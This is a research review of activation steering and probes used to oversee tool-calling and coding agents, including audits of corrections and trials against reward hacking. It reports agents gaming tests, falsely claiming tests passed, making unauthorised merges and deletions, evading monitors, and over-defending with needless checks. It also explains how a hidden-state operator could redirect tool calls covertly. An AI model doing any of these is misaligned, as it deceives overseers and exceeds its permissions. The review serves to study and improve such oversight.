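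The last-layer result is more practical for a supervisor because steering works best at that layer, but still does worse there than directly raising the score of the target tool's name. A developer who controls the model's output scores could do that without building tool vectors. The middle-layer results are more useful as evidence of how models choose tools than as a reason to steer at those layers.

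### Arguments, and agents that mostly use a shell

When steering changes the tool name, the model writes arguments for the new tool. In one example, the request was to set an alarm for 7am, and the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B towards the directions tool. The model generated a call for a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". The argument names fit the new tool, but the request hadn't mentioned a hospital.

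Writing the target tool's name into the prompt and letting the model continue from there worked about as well as steering. On Gemma 3 4B, the arguments matched the new tool's format in 70% of cases with either method. On Qwen 3 4B, they matched in 23% of cases with steering and 27% with the name written in. A harness that can force the start of the model's output can therefore redirect a call just as well as steering can, and it guarantees the tool name.

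The researchers could not steer the tool's arguments. On Gemma 3 4B, they tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool, but every argument value stayed the same in all 30 trials. They made the edit at the last prompt token, before the model had written the tool name, and did not try it where the argument begins.

This seriously limits the method for coding agents that mostly use a shell. `rm -rf build` and `ls build` both have the tool vector for `bash`, so the difference between their vectors is zero and the method can't steer the agent from one command to the other. If the agent also has `read_file`, a supervisor could steer it away from the shell altogether, but that would block the test command as well as the deletion.

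A developer may be able to apply the same method one step later. Once the model has written the opening of the `command` argument, its next token starts the shell command, so the developer could build one vector for `rm` and another for `ls`. The first-token limit would apply again. `git status` and `git push` both begin with `git`, so the developer would have to intervene after that word. Arguments are also less constrained than tool names, because there is no fixed list of possible commands. Wu and colleagues did not test anything like this.

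### What the reading adds to the request

Reading a model's tool choice is useful for oversight only if the overseer learns more from it than from the request alone. On the BFCL benchmark, cosine readings from three instruction-tuned models identified the correct tool for 53% to 74% of requests, while the models themselves named it for 90% to 95%. BGE-small, a sentence encoder given only the request, identified it for 81%.

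The readings looked more impressive on base models, which have not had instruction training. Four of these models named the correct tool at most 10% of the time, but it could be read from their hidden states 61% to 82% of the time. The encoder's score shows that a reading can succeed just by recognising the topic of the request, so these results are weak evidence that the models had chosen the right tool but could not express it.

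Another test shows that the hidden state contains information that the request does not. The researchers kept each request the same but deleted the tool it needed from the list. The three models then chose another listed tool in 35 of 45 cases. The last-layer hidden state after the deletion pointed to the replacement in 22 of those 35 cases, compared with 7 for the hidden state before the deletion. An encoder that reads only the request would give the same answer both times. But a supervisor could also give an encoder the tool list, so the test does not show that the information is hidden from text monitors.

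The evidence closest to real agent work comes from recorded airline conversations. A trained probe read the hidden state just before each tool name and predicted which of five to nine tools the model would call. Across five models, it was right 61% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 27% to 57% for always guessing the most common tool. The probe also worked when the researchers replaced the tool names with arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels around.

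### A warning signal for wrong calls

The tool vectors also provide a rough measure of doubt. If a hidden state is almost equally similar to two tool vectors, the model is more likely to name the wrong tool. The researchers used the gap between the two highest similarities to rank calls on BFCL, and compared it with the model's own output probabilities:

| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC, similarity gap | AUROC, first-token probabilities | AUROC, full-name probabilities |
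|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

With so few errors, the differences between the gap and the full-name probabilities are too small to distinguish from noise. The gap's main advantage is speed. Computing it takes about 0.05 milliseconds once the model has processed the prompt, while scoring every full name takes 138 to 446 milliseconds.

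The signal is too weak to be the only basis for blocking calls. Holding back the 30% of Gemma 3 4B's calls with the smallest gaps would catch 15 of the 20 errors. It would also hold back about 134 correct calls, so only about one in ten of the held calls would be an error. The researchers didn't set a threshold because they had too few errors to choose one.

A small gap also indicates uncertainty between tools rather than danger. An agent that follows an injected instruction to send out a file may have little uncertainty about which tool to use, so its gap could be large.

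### Replacing calls in a longer task

The researchers used the readings to try to correct an agent during multi-turn airline tasks. Before each tool call, the system found the most similar tool vector. If that vector's tool differed from the model's choice, the system replaced the call, unless the arguments did not fit the new tool. The system did not add any steering vectors, so the experiment tested the readout. Other groups have tested steering in running agents.

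Across five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the change in task success ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points. Each model attempted only 20 tasks, so this means between six fewer successes and one more, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On Gemma 3 4B, the best of four layers tested raised success by 10 points, but picking the best of four makes a lucky result more likely.

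On BFCL, the instruction-tuned models chose the right tool much more often than the readout did, so replacing their choice with the readout's whenever the two disagreed would usually have made things worse. Using a disagreement to prompt a second check would be more sensible.

Wu and colleagues also warn that an operator with access to hidden states could misuse the method to redirect an important tool call without leaving any sign in the model's response. In a coding agent, the harness would receive the steered call in the same form as any other, so a supervisor's decision could appear in its log as the model's own unless the system also recorded the intervention. The researchers describe their error signals as a research tool that needs more testing before anyone uses it as a safeguard, and say that independent checks of permissions and argument formats remain relevant. A harness would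 need to run those checks on steered calls too, since their arguments may be invented.

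## Audits of where steered decisions end up

A coding agent about to run `git push` has at least three alternatives. It can ask the user which branch to use, answer in text, or decline because it lacks permission. If steering prevents a wrong push, the agent still has to choose among these, and often only one is right. An agent that should have declined is still wrong if it asks for a branch name, and it may push as soon as the user supplies one.

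Many steering experiments cannot detect this because they count only two outcomes. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), for example, divides decisions into calling a tool and not calling one, so a model that drops an unnecessary call is automatically right. Jiayi Li and Ruizhe Li's *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (September 2026) tracks all four options with an audit called SAKIKO.

Steering can change an agent's behavior in the same way each time but have different effects on how many of its decisions are correct. In one example, an agent can search for flights, and steering makes it ask for more information instead in each of three conversations. In the first, the user hasn't named a departure city, so asking is correct and the number of correct decisions rises by one. In the second, the user wants the status of a flight and no tool can look it up, so the agent should decline. Steering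 replaces one error with another, and the number stays the same. In the third, the user has already supplied every detail, so searching was correct and steering lowers the number by one.

### What SAKIKO counts

SAKIKO sorts errors by what the model should have done and what it did instead. One error type is calling a tool when the model should have declined. Suppose a model makes N errors of one type. After steering, A of them become right, O become wrong in another way, and the rest stay as they were. Meanwhile, B decisions that were right become wrong. Li and Li use these counts to calculate three measures:

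net gain = A − B

target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

target gain = (A − O) / N

Net gain leaves out O, the errors that steering turns into different errors, so it cannot distinguish an intervention that corrects most of the errors it changes from one that mostly replaces them with other errors. The target-hit rate measures how often steering produces the right action when it changes a wrong one. Target gain also accounts for the errors that steering failed to change.

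The audit uses When2Call. The model scores four prepared responses, one for each option, and the highest score counts as its decision. This makes it easy to compare the same decision with and without steering, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it wrote its own reply.

For each common error type, Li and Li train a gate on the hidden state at the last prompt token. They choose the lowest of five thresholds at which at least half of the gate's alarms are real errors of that type. When the gate fires, the system runs the prompt again and adds a steering vector at an earlier layer. In the later tests, they compute this vector from gradients, which indicate how to change that layer's output to make the right response more likely relative to the wrong one.

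For three models, Li and Li fixed the gate, the vector and ten pass conditions, all of which had to be met, before opening a test set of 548 items. The lower end of the 95% interval had to exceed 50% for the target-hit rate and zero for the target gain. Steering also had to beat 59 random directions of the same strength and break no more than 5% of the model's correct decisions.

### A net gain of 55

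The most detailed example comes from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model that Li and Li studied before they wrote the pass conditions. The gate fired on 293 decisions, of which 200 were wrong and 93 were right:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

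Steering raised the number of correct decisions from 93 to 148, a net gain of 55. A random vector gained only 14, so the vector's direction mattered. But steering also turned more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to into errors, and 46 of the 153 errors it changed became different errors.

Net gain also weights every decision equally. If breaking a good decision does more than about twice as much harm as correcting a bad one does good, the 52 breaks outweigh these 107 repairs. For a coding agent, the ratio could be much higher, since sparing the user an unnecessary question saves a minute, while turning a correct refusal into a push could publish customer data.

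The damage looks more severe when measured only against the decisions that steering touched. Steering broke 52 of the 264 decisions the model had right beforehand, which is 19.7% of them, but 55.9% of the 93 correct decisions it touched.

An overseer deciding whether to let the gate trigger steering needs the 55.9% figure, which measures the risk to a correct decision when the system intervenes. The 19.7% figure is lower because it also includes 171 correct decisions that were not steered. Adding easy cases to the test set would lower it without making steering any safer. It is still useful for estimating the total damage on similar traffic.

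The gate's confidence was about as high on the decisions that broke as on those that survived, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. Even among cases where its confidence was at least 0.9, more than half of the correct decisions broke.

However, this was the most damaging of five runs. Net gains ranged from 53 to 67, and broken decisions from 16 to 52. Three of the runs used newly selected thresholds and strengths, so the spread isn't due to chance alone. Even 16 broken decisions would be 6.1% of all correct decisions, above the 5% limit that Li and Li later adopted.

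### Seven models and one pass

Steering beat random directions in five of the seven models, which have 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. The first four rows below show net gain in decisions from the earlier experiments, and the last three show target gain from the tests with fixed conditions.

| Model | Effect of steering | Random directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | Specific effect |
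| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | Average +25, best +50 | Specific effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | Up to 5 of 20 did as well | No specific effect shown |
| Mistral 7B | +12 | 17 of 20 did as well | No specific effect shown |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.6% | None of 59 did as well | Passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.1% | None of 59 did as well | Failed |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.3% | None of 59 did as well | Failed |

On Mistral, even the reversed vector did better than the intended one, with a net gain of 19. The Llama and Mistral results come from secondary records and a steering vector that Li and Li consider suspect, so another vector might still work on those models.

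The three fixed tests all dealt with tool calls that the model should have declined to make:

| Outcome | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that became right | 38 of 87 | 37 of 124 | 17 of 96 |
| Errors that became wrong in another way | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Target-hit rate | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | 60% | 46% | 44% |
| Correct decisions broken, out of those touched | 0 of 6 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 11 |

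Qwen3-4B and Gemma failed because the intervals for the target-hit rate extended below 50% and those for target gain included zero. Qwen3-8B passed, but its gate touched only six correct decisions. Steering broke none of them, yet the true break rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). The fixed conditions counted breaks as a share of all correct decisions, which hid this uncertainty. Li and Li acknowledge that none of the three models would have passed if the conditions had covered only the decisions that steering touched.

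Li and Li also compared steering with a simpler correction. Whenever the gate fired, they left the hidden states alone and shifted the model's output scores by a fixed amount. On Qwen3-8B, the two methods gave these results:

| Outcome | Steering | Shifting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that became right | 38 | 37 |
| Errors that became wrong in another way | 14 | 21 |
| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 2 |

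Neither steering nor shifting the scores was consistently better. Steering changed fewer errors into a different wrong action, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). On Qwen3-4B, shifting the scores corrected 44 errors and steering corrected 37, but shifting the scores also made six correct decisions wrong, compared with one for steering.

Both methods used the gate, so hidden states may be more useful for deciding when to intervene than as the thing to change. Without the gate, steering Qwen3-8B broke 29 of the 176 correct decisions it touched. But the gate lowered Qwen2.5-7B's net gain from 94 decisions to 79.

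*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from gated steering. On six models with up to 14 billion parameters, it reduced unnecessary tool calls from 13.1% to 2.6% of cases and raised the share of needed calls that the models made correctly from 68.9% to 83.1%. Without the gate, steering Qwen3-14B sharply cut unnecessary calls but also reduced correct calls from 76.7% to 58.1%.

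About half of the average improvement in needed calls came from one model, Gemma 3 4B, whose rate rose from 7.8% to 50.8%. The figures are also net, so they don't show how many correct calls steering broke, and they don't include whether a model that dropped an unnecessary call then asked, answered or declined. SAKIKO could provide both pieces of information for the same system.

### How much data a modest effect needs

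The two failed tests may say more about the size of the test set than about the steering. To show that more than half of changed errors end up right, an auditor needs enough errors to change. Li and Li calculated how many would give an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% significance level:

| True target-hit rate | Changed errors needed |
|---|---|
| 73% | 30 |
| 63% | 93 |
| 60% | 158 |
| 58% | 245 |
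| 55% | 620 |

For a true rate p, a rough approximation is:

n ≈ 1.5 / (p − 0.5)²

Halving the margin above 50% quadruples the number of changed errors needed. Qwen3-4B had a rate of 58% but only 64 changed errors in 548 test items. At that frequency, reaching the 245 needed would take about 2,100 items.

Showing that steering is safe can take even more data. To show that steering breaks fewer than 5% of the correct decisions it touches, an auditor needs 59 such decisions with none broken, the same number that Gao's formula gives for false alarms. One break raises the requirement to 93, and three raise it to 153. The Qwen3-8B gate touched six correct decisions in 548 items, so reaching 59 would take about 5,400 items. A more selective gate probably does less damage, but an auditor needs more items to show that it is safe because it touches fewer correct decisions.

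### Signals that can be read but not used

The same audit shows that detecting errors well at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering there will work well. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes at layers 16 to 22 all detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.96. Steering with vectors built at those layers gave net gains on validation data that ranged from 13 at layer 16 to 46 at a later layer. An overseer who chose a layer by its probe's AUROC could not have predicted this difference.

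The problem may be the vector rather than the layer. The vectors in this comparison were differences between average hidden states, and the one at layer 16 was short and poorly aligned with the main direction in which the data varied. The configuration that gained 79 decisions on this model also steered at layer 16. Li and Li describe this analysis as exploratory.

A larger example comes from Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap studied five traits of agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools and attitude to risk. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out more or less of it, then trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish them. The autoencoder's decoder converted the probe's weights w into a steering vector v:

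v = Wᵀw

Here W is the decoder matrix, which maps features back to hidden states. Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios where the agent could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user.

The probes for tool use and risk read the same layer and were almost equally accurate, explaining 79.2% and 79.5% of the variation in their labels. At the highest strength in the main tests, the tool-use vector raised the average number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario. Most of these calls were web searches. The risk vector did not increase such calls in its best condition, and 70% of the scenarios had no tool call at all, compared with 38% without steering.

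At strength 2, the risk vector greatly reduced how often the agent asked the user anything. The effect was 1.29 standard deviations, larger than the autonomy vector's, so Yap's description of the risk direction as "causally inert" isn't quite right. The effect wasn't the one the vector's label suggested, perhaps partly because the labels recorded which kind of prompt the model had read rather than how it then behaved.

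All five vectors mainly shifted the agent from asking the user to acting alone. At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised code execution from 0% to 48% of the agent's tool calls. A developer who steers an agent to use its tools more could therefore also stop it from asking for human help. Yap only steered towards more of each trait, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering towards less would make an agent ask more questions.

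The timing of the steering also mattered. Adding the autonomy vector at every token raised tool calls other than questions by 1.01 standard deviations, and adding it only while the model read the prompt raised them by 0.61. Adding it only while the model wrote its output had no detectable effect. The test used 50 scenarios, enough to rule out an effect as large as that of steering at every token, but not a small one. Yap ran this comparison only for autonomy.

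Yap concludes that the model has committed to asking or acting by the time it finishes reading the prompt. Models that reason before choosing may commit later, as Jia and colleagues found with injected instructions. When Ke and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-4B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted unnecessary calls poorly, with an average precision of 0.08, where 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, average precision was 0.68.

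Ke and colleagues also found that their probes detected wrong arguments with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 once the model had written the call, but steering didn't raise or lower the rate of these errors. A harness could still use the probes to hold a suspicious `bash` command before it runs.

Tests on medical tasks have found similar gaps. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), hidden states distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, but the best of four correction methods fixed fewer than a quarter of the hazards the models had missed. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 ways of steering a model away from a type of reasoning error, and none improved its accuracy. Removing the direction associated with the error lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that correct answers also depended on it. Liu's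 probe was weak, so the gap is less striking than in the hazard study.

Steering can also work when reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that steer a model with over 90% accuracy even though translating them into the words they favor gives nonsense. A developer can't tell from a reading alone whether steering will work, and has to test the intervention itself.

### What carries over to larger models

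Yap's result shows that the gap can occur in a model with 35 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for each token. Three quarters of its layers also pass information forward in a running summary instead of using standard attention, and steering during output may have failed because of that design. One model can't show how common the gap is, or whether it grows or shrinks with model size.

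SAKIKO's accounting applies to a model of any size, but its error rates don't carry over from one model to another. Even Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B got different verdicts. More capable models should also make fewer of these errors, leaving less for steering to repair and more for it to break. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 decisions, and steering repairs and breaks decisions at the rates in the Phi-3.5 example. Steering would then repair at most 27 of the 50 errors and break about 187 correct decisions, a large net loss where the Phi-3.5 example had a net gain. A better gate could prevent much of this damage, but the developer would have to audit it on the new model, with fewer errors to test it on.

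## Trials of steering in agents at work on code

An agent fixing a bug may make a hundred decisions, each of which depends on the files it has read and the edits it has made. Steering that works on one prompt can weaken over a long run, as Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector did for some models in customer-service conversations. Several groups have now steered agents through whole coding tasks and scored the finished work, some to help the agents solve more tasks and others to stop them from cheating.

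### Pulling a drifting agent back

*TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways coding agents go wrong on long tasks. Overthinking agents keep reasoning about information they already have, while overacting agents keep calling tools without using the latest results or finding anything new. With the failing test, an overthinking agent might analyse the same log repeatedly, and an overacting agent might rerun the test without changing the code.

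The researchers labelled the steps of agent runs as overthinking, overacting or calibrated (neither). Hidden states separated the faulty steps from the calibrated ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. The researchers used these states to find two directions, one pointing from calibrated steps towards overthinking and the other towards overacting. While the agent works, TACT measures how far each step's hidden state lies along both directions and pulls it back if it has drifted too far.

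Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, give formulas that show when the correction applies. They measure the position z along each direction in standard deviations from a calibration average, and define a band from −k to k. A version called Cap moves any position outside the band to the nearest edge. A version called Gate multiplies that movement by a strength λ:

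z ← z + λ (clip(z, −k, k) − z)

Here, clip returns the nearest value inside the band. If k is 2, a hidden state at z = 1 stays where it is. Cap moves a state at z = 3 to 2, while Gate with λ = 1.5 moves it past the edge of the band to 1.5. Despite its name, Gate has no separate classifier in this formula, because the band determines when to intervene.

TACT raised the average share of tasks solved across three benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from Python projects), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and CLAW-Eval. Sui and colleagues' best scores were 73.3%, 36% and 61.5%, respectively. TACT also cut the number of steps needed to solve a task by up to 26%.

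### Adjusting the strength during a task

Luan and colleagues rebuilt TACT from its description and ran it on Qwen3.5-27B with Mini-SWE-Agent. They first tried five values of λ on four bug reports from Astropy, an astronomy library. No value was best for all four. At 1.5, the value Sui and colleagues had found best, the agent solved one task that it failed at every other value, but failed one that it solved at three of them. They ran each value only once per task, so chance could easily produce this pattern.

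They then used two learning programs to choose among eight settings. The simpler one keeps one setting for a whole task and, using only task results, gradually comes to favor the settings that succeed. The fuller one can change the setting before each turn, based on its predictions of how well each setting would keep the hidden state inside the band. It corrects these predictions when the task ends.

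That correction is difficult because a task gives one result for what may be a hundred turns under several settings. The program therefore learns about a setting's prediction error only from tasks in which it happened to use that setting throughout:

estimated error for setting j = (R − M) / ρⱼ

R is the task's result, M is the sum of the predictions, and ρⱼ is the probability of using setting j at every turn. The estimate is zero for tasks with mixed settings, and dividing by ρⱼ compensates for these zeros, so the estimate is right on average. Luan and colleagues prove that better predictions bring the program closer to the best fixed setting. But the proof assumes that the reward for each setting at each turn is fixed in advance, whatever the agent did earlier. In real coding, one bad edit changes what the agent can achieve at every later turn.

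These are the shares of tasks solved, with the number of tasks for Terminal-Bench:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% (25 of 89) |
| Cap, fixed setting | 62.0% | 32.6% (29) |
| Cap, task results only | 62.0% | 31.5% (28) |
| Cap, predictions and task results | 65.0% | 34.8% (31) |
| Gate, fixed setting | 57.0% | 30.3% (27) |
| Gate, task results only | 58.0% | 27.0% (24) |
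| Gate, predictions and task results | 63.0% | 32.6% (29) |

The fixed version of Cap scored 7.0 and 4.5 points higher than no steering, in line with the original study. Using both sources of information to choose the setting added another 3.0 and 2.2 points for Cap, and 6.0 and 2.3 for Gate. Choosing it from task results alone lowered scores on Terminal-Bench, where Cap solved one fewer task and Gate three fewer, leaving Gate slightly worse than no steering. Luan and colleagues suggest that the simpler program commits to a poor setting for an entire task. It also had little data, since 89 tasks allow only about 11 tries for each of eight settings.

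The evidence for adjusting the strength is thin. On Terminal-Bench, the gain over a fixed setting is two tasks. In the researchers' simulations, the fuller program overtook the simpler one only after about 50,000 turns, but Terminal-Bench has at most about 11,400, at 128 per task. The lead on Terminal-Bench is therefore more likely to come from the turn-by-turn predictions, or from luck, than from learning. All seven SWE-bench scores are whole percentages, which is very unlikely for unrounded scores on the full 500 tasks. Either the scores are rounded or they come from about 100 tasks, in which case a three-point difference is about three tasks.

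Luan and colleagues did not compare TACT with random vectors, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on its particular directions. But two groups found that agents could solve more tasks with steering applied throughout their runs, which would be unlikely if steering often ruined good decisions. The totals are net, as in the audits by Li and Li, so they hide any tasks that the agent failed with steering but would have solved without it.

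### Cheating when the tests are wrong

A coding agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test or hard-coding the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. The ImpossibleBench benchmark makes reward hacking easy to detect by changing tests to contradict the task description, so that an agent can pass them only by cheating.

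*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, used ImpossibleBench to find a "cheating direction" in a coding model. The method subtracts this direction from the hidden states at several layers, either only while the model reads the prompt or also while it writes. On 103 tasks, the results were:

| Steering | Cheated | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
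| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

In whole tasks, steering on the prompt prevented about four cheats but lost eleven honest solutions, nearly half of the agent's total. Steering throughout prevented seven cheats and lost ten honest solutions, also nearly half.

The thesis also reports results for the tasks on which the model was most inclined to cheat. Steering on the prompt eliminated cheating there and left 31.3% of tasks solved honestly, while steering throughout left 6.3% cheating and 50% solved honestly. The apparent trade-off probably rests on very few tasks. Steering throughout left only one cheat in the full set, and one cheat is 6.3% of 16 tasks. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, steering on the prompt left no cheats and five honest solutions, while steering throughout left one cheat and eight honest solutions. The abstract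 gives no unsteered rates for this subset, so the full set is the better guide to how much steering hurt performance.

The thesis concludes that the model mostly commits to cheating while it reads the prompt. Two other results give this some support. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, steering on the prompt gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the response, and Yap's autonomy vector had no detectable effect when applied only to the output. But steering the model's reasoning can also work well.

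Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested steering on Qwen3.5-27B in coding runs of up to 120 turns. Another language model had labelled sentences in earlier runs where the agent cheated or explicitly declined to. For each kind, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations on those sentences and on the rest of the same run. The two averages pointed partly the same way (their cosine was 0.35), perhaps because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the agent acts. Subtracting the average for declining from the average for cheating removed the shared part and left a direction, u, that points from declining towards cheating.

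They then limited how far the hidden state could go in that direction:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) u

Here, p is the position along u and τ is a threshold. Below the threshold, the hidden state doesn't change. The researchers also trained other vectors directly, adjusting them until honest continuations became more likely and cheating ones less likely.

Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original versions. Limiting the hidden state cut cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the number of tasks solved. Adding a trained vector to every reasoning token worked best, cutting cheating to 0% and raising the solve rate to 82%. Steering can therefore reduce cheating without the loss of honest work seen in the thesis. Constant steering didn't necessarily cause that loss, since it gave the best result here.

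A written instruction worked almost as well as steering. When the prompt included a list of principles against reward hacking, the model cheated on only 2% of the impossible tasks. Instructions also require no access to hidden states. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less effective as the context grows, and warn that adversarial prompts can undo most of their effect. Those are reasonable grounds for developing steering, but steering had no clear advantage over the instruction on the main test.

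### An agent that cannot see its failures

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, steered against a possible cause of cheating instead of cheating itself. They suspected that repeated failure creates a state that pushes the model towards a shortcut. To find this state, they had models write 1,774 short stories in which an everyday job, such as tuning a piano or merging code, was going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of story gave a direction they call task badness.

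In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the agent first edited a forbidden test, then fell sharply. The rise separated runs that cheated from runs that didn't with an AUROC of 0.77. A fixed alarm level would work badly, because 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal identified failing runs but not which of them would cheat. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), which tested agents in household and shopping simulations, also concludes that hidden-state signals are not enough without the context of the decision.

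Steering had a large effect. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting the direction for task badness, at a strength of 0.25 times the hidden state's length, cut the rate to 39%. A direction for desperation cut the rate to 64%, and a random vector made no difference. At this strength, the agent still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

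Stronger steering reduced cheating further but made the agent worse at recognising the problem. The last column covers the runs that did not cheat:

| Strength | Runs that cheated | Replies to a rejection that mentioned the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the highest strength, the agent repeatedly claimed in 13 of 20 runs that the test had passed, even right after reading output showing that it had failed. A supervisor who looked only at the cheating rate would have chosen this setting. A standard check for lost ability could also have missed the problem, because an agent that always claims to have passed will usually be right on a task it can solve. The steered agent solved the solvable version of the same task in all 20 runs.

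This side effect is more serious than a lower solve rate, because people rely on an agent's reports to decide what to check. A separate probe might help verify those reports. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes could predict from an agent's hidden states whether its current code passed the tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. But where tests exist, the harness can compare the agent's claim with the test output instead.

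The effect of steering was less consistent on other models and tasks. Steering cut GPT-OSS's use of a forbidden answer function from 18.7% to 4.0%, and Gemma-4-31B's cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 20%. It had no effect on a second benchmark, where Gemma could copy a competitor's work and the instructions didn't clearly forbid it. The Qwen results show that the direction can influence cheating, but the steering strengths were about ten times the natural rise before a cheat, so natural fluctuations probably explain only part of the cheating.

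### What a count of solved tasks leaves out

Luan and colleagues judge steering only by the share of tasks solved. That is a poor measure of safety because an agent can solve a task in very different ways. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, study choices that have no effect on the result. They call a turn a silent fork if some of the agent's options are appropriate and others are not, but all have the same chance of success:

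P(success | state, action) = c for every action the agent might take

Once the required test has passed, a coding agent can submit its work or run the whole test suite again. Either choice usually leads to a pass. In one set of runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, those that included unnecessary checks succeeded 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. The score does not show which choice the agent made, but the text does, since the researchers identified these choices by replaying the agent's commands. They did not read the model's hidden states, so the study is not evidence that probes reveal choices a text monitor would miss.

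With TACT, the agent takes 26% fewer steps, but it may be skipping redundant tests or skipping checks that the user asked for. The solve rate doesn't show which if the code is correct either way. Luo and colleagues' command checker could, because it flags both unnecessary and missing checks.

Unauthorised writes can go unnoticed in the same way. If an agent fixes the bug but deletes a colleague's remote branch along the way, the project's tests still pass. A program that adjusts steering from task results would not penalize the deletion, and if overstepping permissions helped the agent finish, the program would shift toward settings that allow it. TACT might make such actions less common by reducing needless tool calls, or more common by cutting the time an agent spends thinking before it acts, and the published scores don't show which.

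Measuring unneeded edits requires a different kind of test. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, presents FixedBench, a set of 200 coding tasks in which the right response is to change nothing because someone has already fixed the reported bug. According to AI Council's *How Action Bias Breaks Autonomous Software Maintenance*, leading models edited the correct code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. More reasoning didn't help, and better prompts reduced one kind of failure but increased another. Running TACT on these tasks would be an easy way to find out whether it makes agents more restrained or only more efficient.

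### The missing trial with unauthorised writes

None of these trials tested whether steering stops a coding agent from changing something it had no permission to change. ImpossibleBench comes close, because its instructions forbid the agent from editing the tests. But such edits are nearly always wrong in that benchmark, so a vector that discouraged all edits to tests would do well. Discouraging every `git push` would not work, because pushes are often authorised.

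A suitable trial would use pairs of tasks, like those of Fayyazi and colleagues, that call for the same write but differ in whether the user has authorised it. The agent would work in a sandbox with an imitation remote repository, so that an unauthorised push does no harm and the harness can record it. The researchers would count the unauthorised writes that went through, the authorised ones that steering prevented, and the tasks completed. They would follow each run to its end, in case the agent tried again, and compare the agent's final report with the log, since the strongest steering in *Breaking Bad* produced false claims of success.

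The trial would need a random vector as a control and a written instruction, which worked well for Meek and colleagues, as a baseline. It should also compare steering with a permission rule in the harness that checks the destination of each push. If the rule alone stopped every unauthorised write in the trial, steering could not prevent any more of them.

Real coding sessions would be an inefficient place to start testing steering. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 of them and found severe monitor evasion, including unauthorised merges into the main branch, in about 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that steering had halved a 2% rate, researchers would need about 2,300 sessions with steering and as many without. If agents overstepped in a quarter of unsteered runs, about 150 runs of each kind would be enough to detect a halving, provided the runs were independent.

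Existing benchmarks could supply tasks on which agents often overstep. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give agents harmless requests and record when they go beyond them, for example by deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has 648 tasks, 247 of them in IT and cloud computing, filtered for those on which agents overstepped in at least two of eight attempts. Researchers would have to add matched versions of the tasks in which the same action is allowed.

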